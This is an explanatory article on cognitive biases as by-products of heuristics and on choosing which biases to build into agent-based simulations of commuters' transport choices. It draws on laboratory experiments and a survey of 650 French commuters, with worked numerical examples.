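# Cognitive biases as decision shortcuts, and which of them to include when simulating human choices

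## Heuristics, biases and simulated people: the basic ideas

Lena lives four kilometres from her office and can get there by car, bus, bicycle or on foot. To decide thoroughly, she would have to find out what each option costs, time each trip, judge its comfort and dangers, weigh all this by how much she cares about it, and start again whenever the bus timetable or the price of petrol changed. Few people do this. Lena is more likely to take the car because she took it yesterday, or to dismiss the bicycle because it feels too slow. Psychologists call such shortcuts heuristics. Cognitive biases are the systematic errors that these shortcuts can cause.

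Researchers who simulate commuters, householders or residents facing a fire have to decide which of these biases to give their simulated people. For example, a simulation in which everybody compares all four options afresh each morning may give a city a badly wrong estimate of how many drivers a new cycle lane will persuade to cycle.

### Procedures and errors

A heuristic is a simple procedure for judging or choosing that uses only part of the available information. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated standard of correctness, as opposed to ordinary noise. For example, Lena's guesses about the length of a bicycle ride are biased if they are too high nearly every time, but only unreliable if they are too high on some days and too low on others.

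Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under uncertainty*, explained how heuristics relate to biases with an example from eyesight. People judge how far away an object is partly by how sharply they see it. This works to a degree, because more distant objects in any one scene look less sharp. But people tend to overestimate distances when poor visibility blurs outlines, and to underestimate them when the air is very clear. Judging by sharpness is the heuristic, and the resulting errors in distance are the bias.

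Writers on simulation often treat heuristics and biases as the same thing. *An agent-based model of modal choice with perception biases and habits* (Adam and Gaudou, 2024), for example, describes cognitive biases as heuristics that make decisions easier. The distinction matters to a modeller because it leads to different programs. She can program the heuristic, so that simulated people judge distance by how sharp objects look and their errors change with the simulated weather. Or she can program the bias directly, for example by adding 20% to every distance. This is easier, but her simulated people will overestimate distances even in clear air, when real people underestimate them.

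To call a judgement biased, we have to say what the right judgement would have been. In *Human Rationality in Research*, Hahn (2026) lists the standards that researchers have mostly used: logic, probability theory, decision theory (choosing under uncertainty) and game theory (choosing when the result also depends on what others choose). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, accounts of how people decide with limited time and knowledge typically appeal to either coherence or accuracy. Accuracy means getting the right answer, and we can check Lena's estimates of travel times with a watch. Coherence means that her judgements and choices fit together. If she prefers the bicycle to the car, the car to the bus and the bus to the bicycle, her preferences are incoherent whatever the traffic is like. A person can meet one standard and fail the other. For example,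 a driver who avoids cycling because she believes that a 20-minute ride takes 40 minutes is coherent but inaccurate.

Sometimes the standard for calling a judgment biased is in dispute. In a problem that Tversky and Kahneman made famous, 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time identifies the cab in a hit-and-run accident as Blue. The typical answer is that there is an 80% chance the cab was Blue. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives (0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2), or about 41%, because so few cabs are Blue. Yet some critics hold that the problem has no definite answer without a theory of how witnesses testify. Commuting models have the same problem with criteria such as comfort, which can't be measured objectively as travel time can. Adam and Gaudou treat the median ratings in a survey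 of French commuters as objective. This is a reasonable stopgap, but it makes "biased" mean something close to "unlike other respondents".

### From one commuter to a city

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many individual decision makers, called agents, each follow their own rules while the researcher observes the overall result.

1. The modeller creates the agents and gives each one attributes, such as a distance to work, access to a car, and a level of concern about cost.
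2. She describes the environment: how fast, cheap or safe each way of travelling is.
3. At each time step, which might stand for one morning, every agent applies a decision rule, meaning the formula or procedure that turns its perceptions and priorities into a choice.
4. The program records the choices and updates whatever has changed, such as an agent's travel history or its beliefs. The modeller may also change the environment at this point, for example by adding a cycle lane.
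5. After many steps she counts how many agents use each mode of transport.

Simulating individuals is useful because their combined behaviour can produce results that none of them intended. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) cites a classic example from social science, Thomas Schelling's model, in which agents with an affinity for their own group eventually produce segregated neighbourhoods. Similarly, a small misjudgement shared by many commuters might shift traffic across a whole city or have no effect, depending largely on the decision rule they follow.

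### The multi-criteria score

Many commuting models use a weighted sum as their decision rule. For person *i* and mode of transport *m*, the score is

score_i(m) = Σ_c val(m,c) × prio_i(c)

Here *c* stands for each criterion, such as cost or safety. The term val(m,c) is how well mode *m* does on criterion *c*. Higher values are always better, so a cheap mode gets a high value for cost. The person's priority, prio_i(c), is the weight she gives to that criterion. She picks the mode with the highest score.

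Suppose Lena is choosing between a car and a bicycle, and cares only about speed and low cost. All the numbers are invented and run from 0 to 10.

| | Lena's priority | Car | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Low cost | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Score | | 8×8 + 3×5 = 79 | 6×8 + 8×5 = 88 |

She should cycle. The car is faster, and speed is what she cares about most, but the bicycle's lower cost more than makes up for it. The formula always allows this kind of compensation, which is an assumption about how people choose.

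*An agent-based evaluation of impacts of transport developments on the modal shift* (2018), a study of Tehran by a different research group, uses the same sum with six criteria, including reliability and separate entries for time inside and outside the vehicle. Transport experts rated each mode from 1 to 10, and the researchers rescaled each agent's priorities to add up to 1. Rescaling does not change anyone's choice. Dividing Lena's priorities by 13 changes her scores to about 6.1 and 6.8, and the bicycle still scores higher.

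### Four places where a bias can enter

Adam and Gaudou call the mode of transport with the highest score the rational choice, but Lena drives even though another mode scores higher. To reproduce this, a modeller can change the options Lena considers, the values she perceives, her priorities, or how she updates her beliefs.

Habit can keep a person from considering all the options, because it means repeating a past choice in a familiar setting without comparing them again. Adam and Gaudou's agents keep a list of recent trips, and the frequency of a mode on that list becomes the chance of using it again without any comparison. If Lena drove on nine of the last ten mornings, she has a nine-in-ten chance of driving today without considering the bicycle's score of 88 points. Habit is a heuristic that saves her effort every day, but it leads to systematic error when conditions change and she doesn't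 notice. An option can also be ruled out without any bias. Adam and Gaudou allow cycling only for trips under 15 kilometres, and someone who lives 30 kilometres from work is not making a mistake by leaving the bicycle at home.

Lena may also compare the options but get the facts wrong. Her perceived value for a mode is how well she believes it does on a criterion. Travel-time overestimation means judging that a trip, typically on foot, by bicycle or by public transport, takes longer than it does. If it lowers the bicycle's speed in her mind from 6 to 4, the bicycle's score drops to 72 and she takes the car. If it lowers the speed only to 5, the score is 80 and she still cycles, so the bias doesn't change her choice. Adam and Gaudou represent such errors as multipliers, one for each of six criteria on each of four modes, so 24 numbers describe how an agent's view of transport differs from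 the objective values. Multipliers can also represent choice-supportive bias, the tendency to rate an option higher, and its rivals lower, because one has chosen it. If this bias leads Lena to rate the car 5 for low cost, the car's score rises to 89, one point more than the bicycle's original score.

Priorities can shift too. Suppose Lena sees both modes accurately but has stopped caring much about money after years of driving. With a priority of 3 for low cost, the car scores 73 and the bicycle 72. In Adam and Gaudou's survey, drivers gave price a lower priority than respondents did on average. Driving may not be the cause, however, since people who never worried about price may be more likely to become drivers.

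The remaining place is the updating of beliefs. A simple rule is

new belief = old belief + w × (evidence − old belief)

where w is the weight that a person gives to new evidence. Say that Lena starts with the mistaken 4 for the bicycle's speed, and friends who cycle keep telling her that it deserves a 6. If w is 0.5, a single conversation moves her to 5, and she switches to the bicycle. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, accept or weigh information so that it supports what one already believes. A modeller can express it as a smaller weight for unwelcome evidence. If w is 0.1, it takes six conversations before the bicycle overtakes the car.

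Reactance is resistance to a perceived threat to one's freedom to choose, and it can push a person away from what others urge. In the updating rule, it can make w negative. If an official campaign tells Lena to leave her car at home and w is −0.1, her estimate of the bicycle's speed falls from 4 to 3.8. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises it as saying that the reaction depends on how important the threatened freedom is and how strong the threat seems. A single fixed w would therefore be too crude, because the same facts can have different effects in a friendly leaflet and a stern one.

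Where the modeller puts a bias affects what the simulation predicts. She could also write confirmation bias as a permanent bonus on the perceived values of the car. That is quicker to program, and on the first morning it may give the same choice as slow updating. But evidence never reduces a permanent bonus, whereas with slow updating, six conversations are enough to overcome the bias. A city planning an information campaign would want to know which version is closer to the truth.

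### Calibration and validation

Calibration means setting a model's numbers from data, and validation means checking the model's output against data that the modeller did not use for calibration. Without validation, a good fit can mislead, as an extension of Lena's example shows.

Imagine a city of people who differ from Lena only in how much they care about cost, with priorities spread evenly from 0 to 10. The car beats the bicycle for anyone whose priority for low cost is below 3.2, so 32% drive. If everyone rates the bicycle's speed two points too low, the cut-off moves to 6.4, and 64% drive. If a traffic count finds 48% driving, the modeller can match this figure exactly either by giving half the population the two-point error or by giving everyone a one-point error. She can use the count to set the numbers in either version, but it is not evidence for one account of people's errors over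 the other.

A count from a different situation, kept aside during calibration, might separate the two assumptions. If employers started paying for parking and petrol, the car's value for low cost might rise from 3 to 6. The model would then predict that 90% of people drive if half the population is two points out, and 100% if everyone is one point out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that when programs sort cases into classes, such as fraudulent and legitimate card payments, good performance on the data used for tuning may not carry over to new cases.

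### Why modellers cannot use the whole list

Published lists of biases now run into the hundreds, but not all of the entries are good candidates for a simulation. Some overlap. The "IKEA effect" is, according to the same encyclopedia, a version of the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more because they own it, so a model with both would count much the same tendency twice. For other entries, such as social priming, researchers have had trouble reproducing the original results.

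Some biases may appear only in laboratory experiments. In *Adaptive rationality*, Haselton, Bryant and colleagues sort the evidence for biases into heuristics, error management effects (leaning towards the less harmful mistake) and experimental artifacts, which result from how researchers set up the task. The wording of a question can greatly affect the result. People often wrongly rate a combination of two statements as more probable than one of the statements alone. In one experiment, the share who made this error fell from 77% to 27% when the question concerned frequencies instead of probabilities. A modeller who applied the higher figure to simulated commuters would need some reason to think that choosing a bus resembles answering the probability question. Shortcuts also often serve people well outside the laboratory, which is another reason to be cautious about building laboratory biases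 into a simulation.

A list of biases usually gives each one's name and direction, but a simulation also needs values for how strong the bias is and how many people have it. Ten biases would therefore add 20 adjustable numbers, and switching each bias on or off gives 1,024 versions of the model. A single count of how people travel, with four modes whose shares must add up to 100%, supplies only three independent figures, so a modeller could fit the model to almost any city.

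The biases are also hard to tell apart when they push people in the same direction. Adam and Gaudou describe four that earlier research has linked to drivers' reluctance to change, and all four keep people in their cars. Halo bias leads drivers to dwell on the car's strong points and ignore its weak ones. Ambiguity bias makes them prefer risks they know, anchoring preserves a bad first impression of a new mode of transport, and status quo bias favours leaving things as they are. A modeller who included all four would easily reproduce drivers who stick with their cars, but would not know which bias was responsible.

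## When a bias is the price of a useful shortcut

Modellers who can't distinguish several car-friendly biases by counting drivers may still be able to distinguish them by their causes. A bias caused by haste should grow when people are short of time, while one caused by pride probably won't. Modellers who equate biases with heuristics, as Adam and Gaudou do, suggest that all biases arise in the same way, as by-products of useful shortcuts. Psychologists have developed at least four versions of this claim, but none covers every bias that modellers have put into commuting simulations.

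### Answering an easier question

Tversky and Kahneman described three heuristics. With representativeness, people judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. They guess that Steve, who is shy and tidy, is a librarian rather than a farmer, although there are far more farmers. With availability, they judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so seeing an overturned car makes accidents seem more likely for a while. With anchoring, they start from an initial value and adjust it, usually too little.

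An experiment by Tversky and Kahneman shows anchoring as a shortcut under time pressure. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product on a blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 for the group that saw 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 and 512 for the group that saw the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from there. This gave them an answer in time, but it was much too low, especially if they had started with the small numbers.

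Anchoring also occurs when it seems to save no time or effort. In another experiment, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of United Nations members, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman concluded from results like this that wishful thinking and other motives do not explain the biases they studied, though motives might still explain others.

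Kahneman and Shane Frederick later proposed a common mechanism, attribute substitution, in which a person who faces a hard question answers an easier one instead, usually without noticing. Someone asked how likely Steve is to be a librarian judges how much he is like a librarian. If Lena is asked how dangerous cycling is, she may answer by how easily she can picture a crash. She will be wrong wherever the two questions have different answers. Anchoring fits this mechanism less well, since people who adjust too little are still trying to answer the original question.

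The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected in 1996 that words like "representativeness" are labels, not models. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, illustrate this with two opposite errors. People expect black after a run of reds at roulette, but they expect another success after a basketball player makes several shots in a row. Researchers have attributed both errors to representativeness, so the concept can't be used to predict which error people will make. Kahneman and Tversky replied to Gigerenzer's objection that researchers don't need to define representativeness in advance because they can measure it. They had some evidence for this, since people ranked Steve's possible occupations in the same order by probability as by similarity.

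The evidence from measurement is weaker for availability. Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether each of five consonants appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but two-thirds of participants chose first place for most of them, supposedly because words are easier to recall by their first letter. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer repeated the exercise in 1998 with many more letters. They measured how fast people recalled a first word for each letter and how many words they could recall in a fixed time. Neither measure predicted the frequency judgements.

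The two sides disagree less about whether heuristics work than about how to study and describe them. Tversky and Kahneman called heuristics "highly economical and usually effective" in 1974, and Gigerenzer complains that nearly every experiment in their tradition was designed to show people failing. The objection that terms like "availability" are only labels is serious for a modeller, because she can't program availability until she has decided what her agents remember, for how long, and how a memory changes their estimate of a probability.

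### Why ignoring information can improve a forecast

The usual defence of heuristics is that they trade some accuracy for less effort. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that this concedes too much, because a simple rule can be more accurate than a complicated one even when information and thinking time are free. Their argument rests on a standard formula from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

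Here bias is how far a method's average prediction is from the truth, taken over all the samples of data a person might have seen. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict.

Suppose Lena's bus ride takes 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 12 minutes, and she wants to predict her next ride. The noise is 12², or 144. If she averages her past rides, her method has no bias, but after only two rides its variance is 144/2 = 72, so the total error is 216. If she instead ignores her own rides and assumes that any bus across town takes 35 minutes, her bias is 5 minutes and her variance is zero, so the total error is 25 + 144 = 169. The biased rule has the lower error until she has taken six rides, when the variance of the average falls to 24, just below the rule's squared bias of 25.

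The same thing happens when people fit curves to data. Gigerenzer and Brighton simulated 30 noisy temperature readings from a known seasonal pattern and fitted polynomials, curves that can bend more often the higher their degree. The true pattern had degree 3. A degree-2 curve was too simple to match it but still predicted better than a degree-10 curve, which was flexible enough to follow the noise.

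People can use a simple rule called take-the-best to judge which of two things is greater, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. The rule uses yes-or-no clues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top division.

1. Go through the clues in order of validity, which is the share of correct answers a clue gives when it points to one of the two options.
2. Stop at the first clue that favours one option.
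3. Choose that option and ignore all remaining clues.

Across 20 prediction problems, take-the-best looked up 2.4 clues on average, while multiple regression, which weights and adds all the clues, used 7.7. Regression matched the known data more closely, but take-the-best predicted new cases better.

Someone who chose transport by take-the-best would behave differently from an agent that adds up scores on several criteria. Lena cares most about speed, and the car is faster, so she would drive without considering the bicycle's low cost. If she added everything up, the bicycle would win by 88 points to 79. The success of take-the-best at guessing facts is not evidence that commuters choose this way, because choosing what one prefers is a different task.

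Critics have questioned how general these results are. In 2003, Chater, Oaksford and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network and other complex methods. Take-the-best did as well or better only when the methods learned from a small or moderate share of the cities, up to about 40%. Brighton replied that they had tested the methods partly on the cities used for training, which favours methods that memorise. When he tested them only on new cities, take-the-best outperformed the others at every sample size. But Gigerenzer and Brighton also constructed an artificial environment in which a more elaborate version of take-the-best outperformed the original, so the success of take-the-best depends on the problem.

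In that artificial environment, and in another where take-the-best won, the rule had no statistical bias at all, and its advantage came from lower variance. The argument also shows only that a systematic error can be worth accepting when data are scarce. It doesn't show that any particular bias on psychologists' lists, or an error such as a commuter's exaggerated idea of a bus ride, arose for that reason. If the commuter's error did, it should shrink as she takes more rides.

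### When one mistake costs more than the other

Manufacturers accept many false alarms from smoke detectors because an alarm set off by burnt toast is only a nuisance, while a missed fire can be fatal. Haselton and Nettle argue in *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006) that natural selection has similarly biased human judgement towards the less harmful error. They call this error management theory.

The best rule follows from comparing expected costs. Suppose a resident sees smoke on the horizon and thinks that the fire will reach her house with probability p. If she leaves, she makes a mistake only if the fire doesn't come, so her expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false alarm. If she stays, her expected cost is p × C_miss. Leaving is cheaper when

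(1 − p) × C_false alarm < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

If a needless departure does 1 unit of harm and staying in a real fire does 9, a resident should leave whenever the probability of a fire is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Over 100 days on which the probability is 20%, always leaving is wrong 80 times and does 80 units of harm, while always staying is wrong only 20 times but does 180.

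Haselton and Nettle apply this reasoning to many known biases. For example, people overestimate how often electric shocks accompany pictures of snakes, but not how often they accompany pictures of damaged electrical outlets. Snakes, unlike outlets, endangered our ancestors. Modellers should be careful with the theory because it concerns harms that recurred over evolutionary time. Haselton and Nettle note that people are not naturally afraid of road traffic, which is far more likely to kill them than most things they fear.

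McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, point out that someone like the resident above has no cognitive bias. She believes, correctly, that the probability is 20%, and she leaves because a miss would do serious harm. Their example is the actor George Clooney. If he knows that 2% of women would welcome his advances, and a 1% chance is enough to make an approach worthwhile, he will approach every woman he meets and be rejected 98% of the time without holding any false beliefs. Error management would then be no different from ordinary decision theory. Haselton and Nettle leave room for this confusion because they count behaving as if something were true as believing it.

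McKay and Efferson also suggest how the theory could still hold. If people can't form accurate probabilities, an exaggerated belief may be the best available way to produce cautious behaviour. Some evidence suggests that perception itself is biased. Haselton and Nettle cite experiments with loudspeakers moving on cables, in which listeners judged sounds that were growing louder to be closer than equally distant sounds that were fading. That is hard to explain as a cautious action based on an accurate belief.

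The two versions can produce the same choices until the harms change. Suppose one simulated resident has accurate beliefs and leaves when the probability exceeds 10%. Another multiplies every probability by five and leaves when the result exceeds 50%. Both therefore leave once the true probability exceeds 10%. Now let the harm from a needless departure rise from 1 to 3, perhaps because looters have moved in. The first resident's threshold rises to 3/12, or 25%, so she stays at a true probability of 20%. The second still leaves, because her rule doesn't take that harm into account.

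### The cost of thinking longer

Resource-rational analysis starts from the limits of the brain. Lieder (2020) defines rationality as using the strategies that make the best possible use of limited time and computing power. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn this into a formula. Among all the heuristics that a brain can carry out, the best is the one with the highest value of

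expected usefulness of the result − expected cost of the thinking

Anchoring is one of the main examples of such a bias. In an invented example, Lena wants to know how long it takes to cycle the four kilometres to work. The true answer is 16 minutes, but she only knows that walking takes 48. She starts from 48 and adjusts downwards, halving the remaining error each time. She loses one point for each minute of error, and some points for the time and effort of each adjustment.

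| Adjustments | Estimate (minutes) | Error | Total cost at 3 points per adjustment | Total cost at 6 points per adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | 16 | 19 | 22 |
| 2 | 24 | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 4 | 13 | 22 |
| 4 | 18 | 2 | 14 | 26 |

If each adjustment carries a 3-point penalty, she should stop after three and believe the ride takes 20 minutes. If she is in a hurry and the penalty is 6 points, she should stop after two and believe it takes 24. Her error is systematic, because she always stops on the high side, and it doubles under time pressure. Stopping there is still the best she can do given the penalty for each adjustment. If she had started from the time it takes to drive, the same procedure would have made her underestimate the ride.

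One objection is that a theorist could make almost any bias look optimal by choosing the right assumptions about how much time and effort thinking takes. Lieder and Griffiths answer that their approach is a method for building models that can fail, not a claim that people always make the best use of their minds. Researchers can test such a model by changing how heavily they penalize errors and time, and seeing whether people respond. Lieder and Griffiths cite experiments in which participants moved further from the anchor when errors were heavily penalized, and less far when time was.

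Payment for accuracy made no difference in the wheel of fortune experiment, which seems to contradict this. But payment should help only if more thinking produces a better answer, and someone who knows little about the United Nations has little to reason from. Another difficulty is that finding the best heuristic could take more computation than it saves. *Resource-rational analysis* includes a second formula for minds with limited information about their surroundings, and evolution or experience may have selected a good heuristic without anyone calculating it.

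### Shortcuts, motives and misperceptions

All four accounts explain how a bias could accompany a reasonable way of judging. But a bias may also come from a motive, such as wanting to have been right, or from a misperception, such as a wrong figure remembered for years. When we should expect the bias to change depends on which of these causes it has.

| Cause of the bias | Less time to decide | Accurate information, free of charge | Less pushy wording |
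|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Stronger | Weaker, if it is easy to use | Little change |
| Motive | Little change | Little change | Weaker, if the motive is to resist pressure |
| Misperception | Little change | Weaker | Little change |

Habit is the clearest shortcut in Adam and Gaudou's model, and it is reasonable to make Lena more likely to rely on it when she is late.

**Reactance** is better classed as a motive than as a shortcut. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* quotes a definition of it as "an unpleasant motivational arousal", and the usual test for it makes a shortcut explanation unlikely. Researchers give two groups the same facts about the harm a behaviour does, worded mildly for one group and threateningly for the other. If the second group then intends to engage in the behaviour more, the threatening wording must be the reason, since the facts were the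 same. A modeller therefore has little reason to increase reactance when her agents are in a hurry, but she needs to specify the tone of the messages they receive as well as the content.

**Confirmation bias** is harder to classify, but part of it may be a shortcut. A driver who checks only traffic reports, and never the bus timetable, saves time but learns mostly about the option he already uses. This part of the bias should grow under time pressure, and a modeller can program it as the number of options an agent looks into.

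But Adam and Gaudou also suggest that biases let travellers justify a choice after making it. Such a justification can't have made the choice faster, so it looks more like a motive than a shortcut. In a simulation, it should depend on what a person has at stake, such as a car he has just bought. *Car Stickiness* gives some support to this reading. It reports an experiment in which participants chose between car and bus and received feedback on the actual travel times of both, yet still markedly preferred the car and tended to confirm their first choice. The effort of collecting information can't explain that result, though the effort of reconsidering might.

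**Travel-time overestimation** could have any of the three causes. If Lena overestimates the bicycle trip because she adjusts too little, her estimate should get worse when she is rushed. If she remembers a wrong figure, rushing won't matter, and one timed ride may correct it. If she exaggerates to justify driving, even a timed ride may not change her estimate.

Lena may also not be mistaken at all. Her bus ride lasts 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 12 minutes. If each minute of being late is 9 times as bad for her as each minute of being early, she should accept a 10% chance of being late, by the same reasoning as for the fire. If ride times follow a bell curve, that means allowing about 45 minutes. If she is asked in a survey how long the bus takes, she may well answer "45 minutes", because she plans with that figure. A modeller who reads this as a 50% overestimate will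 add a bias that Lena doesn't have. The modeller's prediction will also be wrong if the city makes its buses more punctual without making them faster, because the biased agent will still expect a 45-minute ride, while Lena will start leaving home later.

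## A survey of 650 French commuters and the biases drawn from it

Survey answers can look mistaken when they aren't, like Lena's answer of 45 minutes for a bus ride that takes 30 on average. Researchers in the French project SWITCH ran into this problem when they looked for biases in the answers of 650 commuters. The project, which includes Adam and Gaudou's model, aims to build a game in which the player plans a town's transport and simulated residents react. The team had to decide which biases to give these residents.

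### Interviews and reading

The team first used interviews and earlier research to pick out three biases: confirmation bias, reactance and travel-time overestimation. They included the last because interviewees almost always overestimated how long it takes to walk or cycle somewhere.

Halo bias and the three other car-friendly biases that Adam and Gaudou describe come from BCG Henderson Institute's *What Drives Drivers* (2020), a consultancy report on why drivers resist carpooling and other new ways of travelling. The report distinguishes biases from social norms, such as buying a car on getting a driving licence. Some of its examples may not be biases. BCG attributes part of people's reluctance to carpool to a dislike of unknowns, such as whether a commuter who shares a ride to work will find one home, but it is reasonable to want to be sure of getting home.

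### The car stickiness experiment

The project's researchers also relied on the laboratory experiment in *Car Stickiness*. *Heuristics and Biases in Travel Mode Choice* (Innocenti, Lattarulo and Pazienza, 2009) gives the details. In 2008, 62 students at the University of Florence each chose how to travel on 50 imaginary trips. They received 150 tokens, paid for each trip with them, and exchanged the rest for cash.

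One group of students chose between the car and the metro. The metro always took 30 minutes and cost 1 token. A 30-minute car trip cost 1.5 tokens, and every five minutes above or below that added or subtracted half a token. On clear roads the car took 25 minutes on average, so its average cost was also 1 token. But if more than 55% of the group drove, congestion added five minutes to every car trip, and if more than 75% drove, it added ten. The students didn't know the size of these effects, but after each round they saw how long both modes had taken. If they had learned to keep their costs down, no more than 55% would have driven.

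Two other groups chose between the car and a bus, which could also be late. For one group, the basic bus fare was 0.8 tokens, so the bus was cheaper on average even when the roads were clear.

| Alternative to the car | Students | Share of trips by car | Average cost of a car trip (tokens) | Average cost of the alternative (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metro, 1 token | 30 | 68% | 1.46 | 1.00 |
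| Bus, 1 token | 15 | 58% | 1.63 | 1.21 |
| Bus, 0.8 tokens | 17 | 50% | 1.48 | 0.96 |

All three groups chose the car more often than was in their interest. Their first choices also predicted their later ones. Students who began with the car took the metro on 27% of their trips, compared with 43% for those who began with the metro. Innocenti and colleagues conclude that the students followed preferences they already had and learned little from the costs they saw in the laboratory.

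The evidence for stickiness is weaker than the name suggests. Someone who likes cars will tend to choose the car in the first round and in later rounds too, so the first choice need not have influenced the others. Students in the metro group changed mode 17.7 times on average, and a person who chose at random, with a 68% chance of taking the car each time, would not change much more often, at about 21 times (49 × 2 × 0.68 × 0.32). The stakes were also low, because at the rate of 10 cents a token given in the students' instructions, a car trip cost less than 5 cents more than a metro trip.

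The students may also have chosen the car because they liked the gamble. The metro's cost was certain, while the car had a 45% chance of clear roads, which would make it cheaper. Innocenti and colleagues suggest that the students took risks because every trip cost them something, and people often gamble when all their options are losses. A taste for risk would also explain why the car was less popular when the alternative was a bus, whose cost was uncertain too. Having another group choose between "option A" and "option B" at the same costs would have helped to separate a taste for cars from a taste for risk. A modeller could reproduce the result by giving agents either a stronger preference for cars or a greater liking for risk, but agents in the two versions would respond differently to a more punctual bus.

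### The questionnaire

To measure biases in a larger group, the project put a questionnaire online from March to July 2023. Adam (2024), in *A survey to measure cognitive biases influencing mobility choices*, describes its three parts:

1. Respondents gave their gender, usual mode of transport, distance to work and number of weekly trips, and said which modes they could not use.
2. They rated from 0 to 10 how important six criteria were to them: ecology (a low carbon footprint), comfort, low cost, practicality, safety and speed.
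3. They rated from 0 to 10 how well the bicycle, the car, public transport and walking did on each criterion.

Each person supplied six priorities and 24 perceived values, all the inputs for the multi-criteria score. But the questionnaire could not measure two of the three biases the team had selected. It had no questions about how long trips take, so the team kept travel-time overestimation based on the interviews. It also included no attempt to persuade anyone, so it could not measure reactance, which is a response to persuasion. Adam later took drivers' low opinion of cycling as a possible sign of reactance.

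The team circulated the questionnaire through university mailing lists and personal contacts, many of them in Grenoble, a city with unusually many cyclists. As a result, 31% of respondents usually cycled, 35% took the bus, 21% drove and 13% walked. In France as a whole, about three-quarters of people drive and 2% cycle. Adam gives national shares of 6% for the bus and 16% for walking, but *A survey about perceptions of mobility* (Adam and Gaudou, 2024) gives 16% for the bus and 6% for walking. Adam argues that the unusual sample matters little for finding biases, because anyone can have them whatever mode they use. However, one of the survey's two tests of rationality depends heavily on who took part.

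### Two tests of rationality

Both tests calculate a score for each mode and compare the best available mode with the one the person uses. The first analysis covered 625 answers and excluded any mode the respondent had called unavailable, cycling for trips over 15 kilometres, and walking for trips over 5 kilometres.

The first test used people's own priorities and their own ratings of the modes. In 443 cases, or 71%, the person's usual mode had the best score. The second test kept each person's priorities but replaced their ratings with the averages for all respondents. The usual mode then had the best score in only 297 cases, or 48%.

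The team interpreted the difference of 146 choices as a sign of bias. If a bus service is equally practical for everyone, people who disagree about how practical it is can't all be right, and the average opinion is probably closer to the truth than a single one. Averaging should therefore remove individual errors. Fewer choices look sensible once these errors are removed, so the errors seem to favour whatever people already do.

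The ratings fit this interpretation. People who used a mode rated it higher than non-users did on 22 of the 24 combinations of mode and criterion. In the other two, walkers rated walking only slightly lower for ecology, and bus users rated the bus only slightly lower for safety. The gaps were widest for practicality and speed, though cyclists and non-cyclists also differed by two points on the comfort of cycling.

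| | Practicality, rated by users | Practicality, rated by others | Speed, rated by users | Speed, rated by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 8.2 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Car | 8.3 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| Bus | 7.2 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| Walking | 8.0 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 2.7 |

The project's 2024 papers use two names for this pattern. The analysis of 625 answers called it confirmation bias, while Adam calls it choice-supportive bias, or post-purchase rationalisation. The second name fits better because the survey recorded how people rate what they have chosen, not how they seek information or respond to it. The two biases also need to be programmed differently. Confirmation bias affects an agent only when it seeks or receives information, whereas choice-supportive bias can raise an agent's opinion of the car as soon as the agent starts driving, without any new information.

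Adam repeated both tests with all 650 answers, using medians instead of averages for the pooled ratings. According to their own ratings, about 80% of cyclists, drivers and walkers had chosen their best available mode, but only about half of the bus users had. According to the pooled ratings, no bus user had chosen theirs.

It is unlikely that all 228 bus users were wrong, and the published averages suggest where the test fails. With the average bus user's priorities and the pooled ratings, walking scores about 297, the bicycle 291 and the bus 275. But half of the bus users live more than about 5.5 kilometres from work, which is more than an hour's walk. The formula lets walking's low cost and small carbon footprint make up for its slowness, and everyone gets the same rating for walking speed however far they have to go. Adam didn't use the distances people gave, because some were absurd (up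 to 2,000 kilometres), and only 13 bus users had said that they couldn't walk. If half of the bus users pass the first test and none pass the second, they account for about 114 of the choices that stop looking rational.

The tests can also miss biases because both rely on respondents' own reports of which modes are available to them. Adam points out that someone may call the bus unavailable because they wrongly think the stop is too far away. That person could pass both tests even if the bus were the better option, because it would be left out of the comparison.

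### The average driver

The survey's averages show how the choice of ratings affects a typical driver. The table gives multi-criteria scores, all calculated with drivers' average priorities.

| | Drivers' priority | Car, rated by drivers | Car, rated by everyone | Bicycle, rated by everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecology | 5.65 | 2.52 | 1.81 | 9.21 |
| Comfort | 7.19 | 8.51 | 7.69 | 6.03 |
| Low cost | 5.63 | 3.84 | 2.68 | 7.74 |
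| Practicality | 8.57 | 8.32 | 6.32 | 6.63 |
| Speed | 7.79 | 8.21 | 6.76 | 6.60 |
| Safety | 6.72 | 7.69 | 7.29 | 4.62 |
| Score | | 284 | 236 | 278 |

The car scores 284 with drivers' own ratings but 236 with the pooled ratings. Under the pooled ratings, the average driver should cycle or walk instead. Walking scores about 279, and even the bus scores 266.

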